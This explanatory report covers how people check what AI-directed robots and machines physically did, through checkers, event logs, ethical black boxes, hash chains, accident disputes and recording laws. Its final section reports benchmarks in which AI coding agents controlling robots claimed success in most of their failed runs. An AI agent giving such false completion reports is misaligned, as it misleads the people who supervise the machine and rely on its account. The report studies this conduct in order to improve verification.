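# Checking what AI-directed robots and machines have physically done

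## What checking a machine's physical actions involves

When an AI system directs a robot, a vehicle or an automated laboratory, the people responsible for the machine often need to establish afterwards what it did. They rarely watched it happen, so checking means working this out from evidence such as the machine's logs, sensor readings, video, a report written by the AI, or the object the machine made or moved. This is hard because even a complete and tidy record can be wrong.

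A checker is any rule, program or model that returns a verdict on whether a task was done. One checker, for a simulated robot arm that has to put an object on a stand, tests only whether the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the commands to both of the robot's grippers read "open". In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the arm grasp a computer mouse, carry it over the stand and lift it, and then sent the open command. On the next simulation step, the checker returned "success" and the run ended, although the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

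Four things can disagree here. The commanded state is what the controller told the machine to do, in this case "open the gripper". The measured state is what sensors report about the machine and its surroundings. A force reading would have shown the fingers still pressing on the mouse, but the checker did not use one. The physical outcome is what is actually true, in this case that the mouse is not on the stand. The completion claim is an AI agent's statement that it has finished its task. This staged test involved no agent, but one controlling the arm could easily have reported "the mouse is on the stand" once its command had gone through.

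A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a program can look up the outcome. On real hardware, people have to infer the outcome from measurements, which have errors. With the real arm used in *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two cameras' estimates of the same object's position sometimes differed by up to 1.5 cm, which is half the tolerance of the checker above.

### How an AI comes to control a machine

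A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text, so it can describe a scene or judge from a photograph whether a mouse is on a stand. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm motions. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to connect a general-purpose model to a robot. The model can set the force of each motor, write the code that controls the robot, or supervise a separate network that handles the movements.

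An AI agent is a model that works in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes how such an agent can use a robot as a tool, much as it uses a calculator or a web search. The agent can send a tool call, which is a short structured message such as "pick up the mouse" that ordinary software turns into motion. Or it can write a program that issues many actions and reads the sensors between them. The difference matters for checking because a long program can run through a dozen movements before the model receives any results.

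An agent can use a tool call to report that it has finished a task. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a set of robot tasks for agents that write code, the agent ends its attempt by calling a function named "done" with a written report and a true-or-false claim of success. The benchmark compares that claim with the verdict of a separate verifier, which the agent cannot see. False claims are common enough that several benchmarks now count them.

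*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores to separate what an agent did from what it reported. World-state completion, W, is 1 if the final state of a simulated house meets the goal and 0 otherwise. Benchmark success, B, is 1 only if W is 1 and the agent also ended with a report that matches that state. An agent that turns on a lamp and then wanders until its steps run out gets W = 1 and B = 0. An agent that never reaches the lamp gets zero on both scores, as does one that leaves the lamp off but reports success. The paper therefore labels false reports separately.

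Knowing when a task is done is hard for the machine as well as for its supervisors. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists it among the hardest challenges in robotics. The model it presents, made by Google, watches live video and calls robot controls as tools.

### From the world to the person

Between the mouse and the person who asks about it, evidence passes through five steps, and each can fail.

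1. Sensing turns the state of the world into signals. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists visual, contact and force observations, along with proprioception, a machine's readings of its own joints. A sensor can be badly placed, out of range, miscalibrated or deliberately deceived.
2. Recording stores the signals with their times. A recorder can lose data or omit the one quantity that later matters, and someone can alter the file. A tamper-evident log, built so that later changes leave a detectable trace, addresses only the last of these.
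3. Comparison sets the record against a rule, such as "within 3 cm", or against a reference model, a description of how things should be. A reference model may be a design drawing or a digital twin, which is a computer model of a particular machine or place that its sensors keep up to date. The rule can leave out a condition, and the reference model can be out of date.
4. Display or report puts the result before a person as a light, a chart, a paragraph or a drawing laid over the live scene. A correct result misleads if its label is ambiguous or the overlay sits beside the object it describes.
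5. Human judgment comes last, and the person may be hurried, short of context or flooded with alarms.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, involved no AI, but it shows failures all along this chain. A relief valve opened as designed but then failed to close, and reactor coolant escaped through it. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators read the light as proof that the valve had closed, and the leak went on for over two hours. They took a command as evidence of the physical outcome, the same mistake that led the checker to accept the mouse.

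Other steps failed too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument measured whether water covered the reactor core, so the staff judged by the water level in a different vessel, which misled them. Several instruments went off their scales. The printer that logged alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. The emergency procedure for a stuck valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone shut the backup valve. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the staff could not silence the unimportant ones. Luckily for investigators, the manufacturer had left in place a temporary data recorder installed for the plant's start-up, and it preserved much of what they later needed.

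### Two kinds of error

A false success is a claim or verdict that a task was done when it was not. A missed success is a verdict that a task failed when it was done. Song and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a robot told to shake a bottle only lifts it, and the checker accepts this. In the second, a robot picks up two bottles as instructed, but another checker rejects them because its code also requires the bottles to be at the centre of the table.

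The vocabulary varies between papers. Song and colleagues call a missed success a "silent failure". *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of software agents, has the same phrase in its title but is about false success, which it defines as a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the state of its environment.

How much each error matters depends on what people do with the verdict. In a warehouse, a false success means that the stock record lists a parcel on a shelf when it is on the floor. Someone later finds and fixes the mistake with modest effort. A missed success sends a worker to inspect a shelf that is in order, which is trivial once but wastes a lot of labor if it happens with every tenth parcel. False successes are more serious in a laboratory. If the record wrongly shows that a robot added a reagent, the measurement is attributed to the wrong mixture,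 and later experiments may build on it. A missed success there can lead people to discard a good sample, which matters most when material is scarce.

On the road, either kind of error can injure people. If a check wrongly reports that the brakes have engaged, there is no time to check again, and if it wrongly reports that they have failed, the car may stop in moving traffic.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 checking methods, points out that when a checker selects training examples for a robot, counting a failure as a success makes the robot learn from the failure, and missing a success discards usable data. When a checker decides in real time whether an action may go ahead, an error can damage the hardware.

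### Balanced accuracy

Failures are often rare, which can make a useless checker look good. Suppose a robot arm tries 1,000 times to put a mouse on a stand and succeeds 950 times. The counts below are invented.

| Checker | 950 real successes | 50 real failures | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always returns "success" | 950 right | 0 right, 50 false successes | 950 / 1,000 = 0.95 | (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50 |
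| B: examines the scene | 855 right, 95 missed successes | 45 right, 5 false successes | 900 / 1,000 = 0.90 | (0.90 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.90 |

Checker A has the higher plain accuracy but has never caught a failure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real successes and the share of real failures that the checker judged correctly. Guessing gives 0.50. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing among AI judges because it does not depend on how common failures are in the test set or on which class counts as "positive".

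They also show how an imperfect checker distorts a measured success rate. Let *x* be the true success rate, *s* the share of successes that the checker passes and *f* the share of failures that it passes. The measured rate is then

*y* = *s* · *x* + *f* · (1 − *x*).

For checker B, *s* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.10, so an arm that succeeds 95% of the time appears to succeed 86% of the time, and one that succeeds 85% of the time appears to succeed 78% of the time. The ten-point gap between the arms shrinks to eight points because it is multiplied by *s* − *f*, here 0.80. This factor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 0.50 it is zero, so good and bad arms appear to succeed equally often.

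Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, which suits few real settings. It also doesn't show how far to trust a particular verdict. Only 5 of checker B's 860 "success" verdicts are wrong, but 95 of its 140 "failure" verdicts are, so a person who responds to each reported failure will find nothing wrong about two times in three. If half of all attempts failed, B's balanced accuracy would still be 0.90, but one in ten of its "success" verdicts would be false. Anyone relying on a checker therefore needs both error rates and some idea of how often the machine fails.

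### Checking, predicting and explaining

Checking what a machine did differs from predicting what it will do, but the literature often treats the two together. Wan and colleagues, for example, use "verifier" for methods that act before, during and after a run. One method used before a run computes every position a robot could reach while following a plan and rejects the plan if any of them overlaps an obstacle. This can give a strong guarantee if the assumptions about the robot's dynamics and the obstacles hold, but it provides no evidence that the robot later followed the plan. Monitoring during a run can combine checking and prediction, since a monitor reads measurements taken so far and may forecast the rest of the run.

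*Multimodal Embodied Agents* advises assessing an outcome separately from attributing a failure. The mouse, for example, may have stayed in the gripper because a finger jammed, because the open command never reached the motor, or because the run ended before the fingers could move. The release failed in all three cases, but each cause needs a different repair. Why an AI agent chose a particular action is a further question, more about the model than the machine, and a persuasive answer to it does not establish that the action took place.

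### What makes evidence independent

An independent witness is a source of evidence that does not share the errors of the source being checked. The value of a second witness follows from a simple product:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong).

Suppose a camera system wrongly reports that the mouse is on the stand in one failed attempt out of ten. A scale under the stand errs just as often, but for unrelated reasons, so both will be wrong together in about one failed attempt in a hundred. If the second check is instead another picture from the same camera, and that camera is out of alignment, the second picture will almost certainly mislead whenever the first does, and the combined error will stay near one in ten. Repeated readings reduce random noise because it averages out, but they don't reduce a constant offset, so two readings from one faulty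 sensor should count as a single piece of evidence.

Shared faults are often harder to see than a crooked camera. Two cameras may depend on the same bad calibration, and two AI models may have been trained on similar data. The problem is worst when a robot's own model grades the robot's work. Wan and colleagues note that such scores are the easiest to obtain, but that the model will give a high score to a failure it does not recognise.

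Researchers try to make checks independent by controlling what each party sees. Chen and colleagues give their agents no signal that an action has worked, because an agent could report correctly just by repeating such a signal. When Song and colleagues test a checker, they show an AI reviewer the instruction, the pictures and the checker's verdict, but not the checker's code, so that the code's logic cannot influence the reviewer's judgment. This removes one way for errors to spread, but the reviewer can still make its own mistakes, such as misreading a dark picture.

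At Three Mile Island, two readings that did not depend on the signal behind the indicator light showed that the relief valve was open. The pipe that drained the valve was far too hot for a closed valve, and water was collecting in the sump of the reactor building. The operators discounted the hot pipe because a slight leak had kept it warm for some time before the accident.

Written records need the same scrutiny. An agent might read "gripper open" in a log that stores only commands, then report that it has released the mouse. The log and the report together are a single piece of evidence that the command was given, and neither shows where the mouse is.

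## Logs and event recorders

A useful log records commands, sensor readings, how the motors responded, why the controller chose each action and whether a person intervened. Someone has to decide what to log before anything goes wrong, because an investigator cannot retrieve data that the machine never stored.

### What a useful log holds

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) describe what a recorder should keep for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. They include sampled camera images and sound, touches on its screen, its speech, its battery level, its network connection and its position in the room. They also include the control system's commands to the motors, the high-level decisions behind those commands, and sampled joint positions. For spoken orders, the recorder would ideally keep both the raw audio and the speech recognizer's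 text. An investigator can compare the two to tell whether the robot misheard an order or was given a bad one.

If a robot takes its orders from a general-purpose AI model, its log also needs to record the model's exact input and output, and the versions of the model and the control software. Only the exact input and output can show whether the picture the model received had the mouse in the gripper or on the stand. The versions matter because a supplier may update the model between the accident and the investigation, and testing the new version reveals little about the old one. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe an audit system for groups of AI-directed machines that reruns an incident with one command removed to see whether the harm still occurs. The rerun is exact only if the operator has kept the same model weights, random seeds and serving set-up. If the model runs on another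 company's servers, repeated reruns give a statistical estimate instead.

Human interventions need their own entries as well. If a remote operator takes over a delivery robot for twenty seconds and the log leaves this out, the movements will look like the AI's.

Log entries are more useful when they refer to each other. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) presents a format for a robot's running description of its surroundings. Each fact, such as "the mouse is on the stand", can include a reference to the observation behind it and a confidence between 0 and 1. Every change to the description gives it a new revision number, and the planner can record which revision it used. An investigator can then trace a bad decision back to the revision, the false fact in it, and the camera frame that produced that fact.

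### The ethical black box

Aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that all robots carry an equivalent that continuously records sensor data and the robot's internal status. They call it "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy a robot without one.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for event recorders in social robots, which are robots that interact directly with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behavior. The recorder holds one record about the robot and the person responsible for it, one about the recorder's contents, and a long series about the robot's operation. Each operational record has a date, a time and a selection of the fields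 below.

| Field | What it holds | Status in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| botT | Time on the robot's own clock | Required |
| actD | The position or value demanded of a numbered actuator, such as a motor | Optional |
| actV | The actual position or value of that actuator | Optional |
| tchS, irSe, gyrV, accV and others | Readings from touch, infrared, rotation, acceleration and other sensors | Optional |
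| camF, micI | A camera frame or a sound clip | Optional |
| txtC, txtR | A text command to the robot and its reply | Optional |
| decC | A code for the robot's decision, with a reason if there is one | Optional |
| batL, wifi | Battery level and network connection | Optional |
| sysX | Anything else the manufacturer chooses | Optional |
| chkS | A checksum, used to detect damage to the record | Required |

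The draft has separate fields for demanded and actual values, which distinguishes the commanded state from the measured state. The Three Mile Island indicator light lacked this distinction. But both fields are optional, so a recorder could meet the draft while storing only commands. The draft's sample record, for a two-wheeled robot, gives the actual angle of each wheel but not the angle the controller demanded.

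The draft also lets the manufacturer define what the decision codes mean, so an outsider needs the manufacturer's list to read them. It has no dedicated field for an AI model's version, which would have to go under "anything else".

The suggested sampling rates are low. By default the recorder would store motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and camera frames every ten. A robot moving at 1.5 meters per second covers three meters between two motor records, and a collision can begin and end in that time. When the recorder is full, it writes the newest record over the oldest, so one with room for 400 records would keep about 13 minutes at the two-second rate. If the robot keeps working after an accident, new records eventually overwrite the evidence. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours, according to Winfield and colleagues' 2020 paper, and some car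 recorders as little as 30 seconds.

The best-documented ethical black boxes are prototypes from RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft standard. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield mentions recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, and calls the draft incomplete because it specifies only the data and their format. The project later presented the draft for comment to experts and policy makers at a British parliamentary group's roundtable, as described in the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. The draft was then still far from being a rule that manufacturers must follow.

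### A recorder in a staged accident

RoboTIPS also tested a recorder with investigators who did not know what had happened. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse accident that volunteers acted out in Bristol in February 2024. "Paul", who wore a powered exoskeleton on his arms, got into a scuffle with his co-worker "Mike", who fell. Paul then went back to lifting boxes alone. A box hit him in the face, and a supervisor found him on the floor. Two volunteer investigators arrived afterwards, interviewed everyone and read the log.

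The recorder stored twelve values once per second. Six covered the electrical activity of Paul's muscles and the resulting decisions to move the exoskeleton, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A minor fault that day kept the muscle readings out of the log.

In the scuffle, Mike claimed that Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which supported Paul's account, but the investigators could not be confident without the muscle readings. In the second accident, every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organizers had disconnected it as part of the plan.

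However, a failed recorder could also produce all-zero records. The investigators could not have ruled this out from the zeros alone, and the discussion afterwards led to a proposal for a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing only that the robot is powered up and working. They also found the muscle data hard to understand and asked for a tool to plot or replay the log. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

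### Clocks

Investigators often need to know which of two events came first, and the events may be in logs with different clocks. The draft standard asks for both the recorder's time and the robot's time for this reason. A small disagreement can reverse the apparent order of a command and a collision, as in this invented case of a delivery robot whose controller and bumper sensor keep separate clocks:

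- The controller's log has a "stop" command at 14:03:10.20.
- The bumper's log has an impact at 14:03:10.05.

The logs show the impact 0.15 seconds before the stop command. The robot seems to have detected the obstacle only by hitting it, so an engineer would look for a fault in its vision. But if the bumper's clock was 0.40 seconds behind the controller's, the impact came at 14:03:10.45 on the controller's clock, 0.25 seconds after the command. In that case the robot did not stop in time after the command, and the engineer should examine its brakes and speed.

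Two devices can measure the offset between their clocks by exchanging messages, a method that computers use to set their clocks over the internet. The controller notes the time *t*₁ when it sends a message. The bumper notes the time *t*₂ when it receives the message and *t*₃ when it replies, both on its own clock, and the controller notes the reply's arrival at *t*₄. If the messages take equally long in both directions, the offset of the bumper's clock is

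offset = [(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)] / 2.

With *t*₁ = 100.000, *t*₂ = 99.610, *t*₃ = 99.615 and *t*₄ = 100.025 seconds, the offset is (−0.390 − 0.410) / 2 = −0.400 seconds. The messages spent a total of 0.020 seconds in transit. Even if one direction took nearly all of that time, the estimate would be wrong by at most half of it, 0.010 seconds.

The order of two events is certain only if this error bound is smaller than the time between them. Here the uncertainty is 0.010 seconds and the impact came 0.25 seconds after the command, so the order is certain. If the investigators knew the offset only to within 0.3 seconds, they could not tell which event came first. Clocks also drift, so an offset measurement becomes less accurate with time. A clock that runs slow by 20 parts per million loses about 1.7 seconds a day. When nobody measured the offset in time, investigators can sometimes align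 two logs by an event that appears in both, such as a jolt recorded by a video camera and an accelerometer.

Time stamps can be wrong for more ordinary reasons. In the draft standard's own sample log, a user's "Run" command is listed between records stamped 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but is stamped 08:40:27.100, the same time as an earlier "Halt" command. This is probably a copying error. Sorting the records by time would make the robot appear to have received "Halt" and "Run" at the same instant. A sequence number on each record would preserve the order in which the recorder wrote them.

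### How a hash chain works

Even a complete log with good clocks can be edited later. The checksum in the draft standard reveals accidental damage, but it is not cryptographic, so a person who alters a record can easily compute a matching checksum. A hash chain is a common way to build a tamper-evident log.

A cryptographic hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and a tiny change in the data gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. SHA-256, the function that Li uses, produces 64 characters. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also depends on the hash before it:

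*h*ᵢ = H(recordᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

1. The recorder hashes the first record and stores the result, *h*₁, next to it.
2. It hashes the second record together with *h*₁, which gives *h*₂.
3. It goes on in this way, so that each hash depends on every record so far.
4. A reader later repeats the whole calculation and compares the results with the stored hashes.

A toy function makes this easy to follow by hand. It adds three times the record to seven times the previous hash and keeps only the last two digits, starting from a previous hash of 0. The records are three readings of the force on the gripper's fingers, in newtons. Someone later changes the second reading, taken just after the "open" command, from 6 to 0 so that the gripper appears to have let go.

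| Record | Original reading | Original hash | Edited reading | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 44 | 0 | 26 |
| 3 | 5 | 23 | 5 | 97 |

If the forger changes only the reading, the stored hash of 44 no longer matches it. If the forger also replaces 44 with 26, the third hash no longer matches. The forger therefore has to recompute every hash from the edit onward, which takes a computer a moment and produces a consistent log. Only someone who knows that the last hash used to be 23 can then detect the edit from the log.

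For this reason, the chain needs an outside copy of its latest hash, held by someone the forger does not control. The copy also reveals whether records have been deleted from the end of the chain. If someone deletes the third record, the first two still form a valid chain, but its last hash is 44 instead of the 23 in the outside copy. An outside copy protects only the records that existed when its holder received it, so the recorder has to send the latest hash regularly.

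A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote the record. The writer signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This stops anyone without the secret key from forging entries in the writer's name, but the writer or someone who has stolen the key can still sign a rewritten log.

Li tested a hash chain on logs from 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot. The test made four copies of each log and corrupted each copy in a different way: altering a record, deleting one from the middle, swapping two neighboring records, or duplicating one. The software detected all 412 corruptions. A check of plain log files detected none, but it only tested whether a computer could parse them, so the comparison is weak. Li notes that the tests don't cover logs with the end cut off or logs that someone has replaced entirely.

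The chain added only 1.72% to the size of the files, but a log of 500 records took 52 seconds to build because the software rechecked the whole chain before adding each record. This version could not have kept up with the simulated robot, which produced 50 frames per second. The implementation caused the delay, since adding a record to a hash chain requires only the previous hash, which the program could keep in memory.

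### Who holds the outside copy

The technique of linking records by their hashes is decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for software agents, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and cites Certificate Transparency as an example of tamper-evident logging at the scale of the internet. Recent proposals differ mainly in what they record and who receives the hashes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that others still have to trust an operator that runs the log within its own systems. It proposes publishing hashes of selected records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite, while keeping sensitive records private.

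In Du and Chen's proposed system, machines and AI models sign every message they send each other. At regular intervals, the recorder hashes the messages in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the Merkle root, remains. The vendor, software provider, factory operator, insurer and regulator, who have opposing interests, each keep a copy of the root. The operator can also prove that one message belongs to a batch of 1,000 by revealing about ten hashes, without disclosing the other 999 messages, which may contain trade secrets or video of bystanders.

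Each message also lists the hashes of the messages that prompted it. If an arm's message cites an order from the planner, the order must have existed first, even if the clocks show otherwise. If the cited order is missing from the log, the citation reveals the gap, and Du and Chen's software gives a range for each party's degree of responsibility for the accident instead of a single figure. Destroying evidence therefore makes the result visibly less certain but does not clear anyone.

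### What a hash chain cannot fix

A hash chain protects whatever data the recorder received, even if it is wrong. Suppose the gripper's force sensor is stuck at zero while the fingers still hold the mouse. The recorder stores "0 newtons", hashes it and sends the hash to an outside party. Anyone can later verify that this wrong reading has not changed. The same problem arises when someone deliberately makes a sensor give a false reading, which a later section covers.

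A chain also cannot reveal an event that never reached the recorder. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system for AI agents, protects the events it records but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that all events arrive. Du and Chen's citations help only with messages that someone cited or acknowledged, and their guarantees assume that the machines influence each other only through the recorded channel. If a worker shouts an instruction, or one robot pushes a crate into another's path, the record contains no message to explain what followed.

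Sampling leaves gaps too. Li's 103 simulated runs contained 78,369 frames, but the test logged only 50 per run, about one in fifteen. All the logs still passed their integrity checks.

If a log has no entry for an event, the event may not have happened, or the machine may have failed to detect it. Winfield and colleagues' 2020 paper gives an invented example in which Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen and her care robot's log has no entry for the fall. The log does show that the robot had been losing its connection to the sensors in her home and that its own sensors were producing errors. Those entries explain why the fall is missing. Without them, someone might have taken the log as evidence that Rose never fell.

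### Disputes over real accidents

After a real accident, getting the log is often the first difficulty. Winfield and colleagues note that investigators of crashes involving automated cars have needed manufacturers to explain the software and supply data from proprietary recorders. The manufacturer may have the most to lose from the investigation. Robots have no system comparable to aviation's, where rules allow accident investigators' material to be used only to improve safety, which makes it easier for people to be open.

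On October 26, 2026, a delivery robot and a city bus collided at a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia. Bolt offered the delivery service, and Starship Technologies operated the robot. In ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, the municipal transport company said the robot had entered the crossing on a red light, up to nine passengers had been injured when the driver braked, and the robot had left before the police arrived. The company had video from the bus showing the collision and the robot being pushed along the road.

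Starship disputed that the robot had fled. In ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said the robot had contacted a back-office team whose task was to move it off the road, and had waited by the curb. He said it stayed at the scene for about ten minutes and that the bus had left too. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, states that Starship based its account on telemetry, the data the robot sends to the company. The ERR News article does not mention telemetry.

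The two accounts may not conflict, because a robot can move to the curb, wait ten minutes and still leave before the police come. But reports of Starship's account differ on the order of events. According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, the robot stayed for about ten minutes and then contacted the team to be moved off the road. A log with reliable times for the robot's position, its call for help and the operator's commands could settle the order. Starship holds that log, and the transport company holds the bus video. Starship said it would share the results of its internal investigation with the police and the public, but those results may not include the log.

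The log's record of the red light would also need careful reading. Aaviksoo said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot. If so, the robot may have logged that it was safe to cross, and the entry would accurately record what the robot concluded even though the light was red.

On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled toward the curb and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated on Cruise's behalf, reported in January 2024 that the company had the video and knew of the dragging by the next morning. Staff tried to play the video for regulators, but a poor internet connection disrupted it in some meetings, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise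 also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024, the US Department of Justice announced that Cruise had admitted to filing a false report and would pay a $500,000 fine.

The original record was sound in this case, so a hash chain would have made no difference. The company held the video and chose how to present it, and officials without their own copy could not check the summary. A technical review published with Quinn Emanuel's report found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the software's description of the event was also wrong.

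**Benavides v. Tesla.** In April 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In the lawsuit, Tesla maintained that it did not have certain data from the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's computer. The data showed that within minutes of the crash the car had sent a package of data to Tesla's servers and then marked its local copy for deletion. Tesla then found its copy, and its lawyers denied that the company had deliberately hidden it. That month a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the blame and awarded damages of about $243 million against it.

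The plaintiffs could read the record only because they had the physical computer, a court case and an expert who could retrieve deleted files, and most people hurt by a machine have none of these.

**Tesla's robotaxis.** US regulators publish data on crashes of automated vehicles, including a written narrative of each one, but companies can ask them to withhold the narrative as confidential business information. Tesla did so for its robotaxi service, which began in 2025. Until Tesla released the narratives in May 2026, the public could see the date and place of each crash but not Tesla's description of it. Even a full narrative is the company's own summary, and the company keeps the sensor data behind it.

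### Recording duties

Legal duties to keep such records are recent, and several have not yet taken effect. Ten Holter, Kunze and colleagues (2024), in *What's missing from this picture?*, examine the rules for recorders in automated vehicles and treat access to the data as a separate problem from collecting and storing it. The rules differ as much on access as on what machines must record.

**EU AI Act.** High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that provide or use them must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. This obligation is not yet in force, although Du and Chen describe it as if it were. An amendment postponed it to December 2, 2027, and, for AI built into certain regulated products, to August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*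 (July 2026).

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from January 20, 2027. Machines must keep a log of interventions in their software and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. For autonomous machines whose behavior can evolve, the manufacturer must also enable recording of the safety system's decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. The stated purpose is to show national authorities, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the rules, and these provisions don't give an injured worker the right to read the log.

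**UN vehicle rules.** *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes two kinds of recorder developed through the UN's vehicle regulation body. An event data recorder captures how a vehicle moved around the time of a crash. A data storage system for automated driving records who or what was in control. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, requires such a system in cars with automated lane keeping. The system must log when the automation switches on or off or prompts the driver to take over. These rules bind only the countries that apply them, and the United States does not.

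**US crash reporting.** Since 2021, a standing order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies write these reports from their own data, and Cruise's false report was one of them. A separate federal rule specifies what a car's event data recorder must capture but does not require carmakers to install one.

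## What AI agents say they have done

Few people read a robot's log to find out what it did. A supervisor usually sees the AI agent's own report first, because it is in plain language and arrives as soon as the agent stops. Three benchmarks from 2026 compare such reports with what happened, and in all three the agents made many false claims of success.

### How often claims of success are false

Bai and colleagues tested two AI agents on 30 simulated tasks, ranging from setting a table to finding a fake coin with a balance. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent controlled a robot through 13 interfaces. In some, it set the angle of every joint, and in others it could order a whole operation, such as picking up an object. It either issued one action at a time or wrote programs that could combine several.

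The agents received camera images and readings from the robot's joints. Each run continued, even if the robot had reached the goal, until the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of turns or time. A separate program then used the objects' recorded positions to determine whether the agent had succeeded, and the agent never saw the result.

The analysis of completion claims covers one run for each pairing of a task with an interface, which makes 390 runs per agent. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

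| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a claim of success | 369 of 390 (94.6%) | 358 of 390 (91.8%) |
| Failed runs | 117 | 110 |
| False claims of success | 96 | 78 |
| False claims as a share of all claims | 96 / 369 = 26.0% | 78 / 358 = 21.8% |
| False claims as a share of all failed runs | 96 / 117 = 82.1% | 78 / 110 = 70.9% |

The last two rows differ so much because one divides the number of false claims by all claims of success, and the other divides it by all failures. Both agents succeeded in 70% of runs or slightly more and claimed every success, so there were over three times as many claims as failures. Someone who has just received a claim of success needs the lower rate, about one in four, while someone who counts on the agent to admit its failures needs the higher one. Only 21 of Claude Code's 117 failures ended without a claim of success.

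The lower rate also depends on how hard the tasks are. If an agent succeeds in a share *x* of runs, claims all its successes and also claims success in a share *c* of its failures, then

share of claims that are false = *c*(1 − *x*) / [*x* + *c*(1 − *x*)].

For Claude Code, *x* is 0.70 and *c* is 0.82, which gives a share of 0.26. The share rises quickly as *x* falls if *c* stays the same.

This matters for physical robots because the agents did worse on them than in simulation. Bai and colleagues ran 650 trials on a real arm, covering five tasks with five layouts each, 13 interfaces and two agents. A human operator judged the outcomes. Claude Code succeeded in 39.4% of its trials and Codex in 56.9%. The published data on how often the agents claimed success cover only the simulated runs. If the agents claimed success after the same share of failures on the real arm as in simulation, about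 56% of Claude Code's success claims and 35% of Codex's would be false.

In one real trial, a program written by Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and the agent wrongly declared the task complete. Long programs may make such mistakes more likely because they give the agent fewer chances to look at the scene. A simulated comparison with 90 runs per method gives this some support. When Claude Code issued one action at a time, it claimed success in 27 of 38 failed runs (71.1%). When it wrote programs, it claimed success in 19 of 22 failed runs (86.4%). Programs therefore led to fewer false claims in total, but a larger share of their failures were reported as successes.

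### A second look at the same pictures

Bai and colleagues then examined whether the agents could have noticed their failures. They gave a judge the task instruction and the last images the agent had received from each camera before declaring completion. The judge, GPT-6 Astra in a new session with no history of the run, recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

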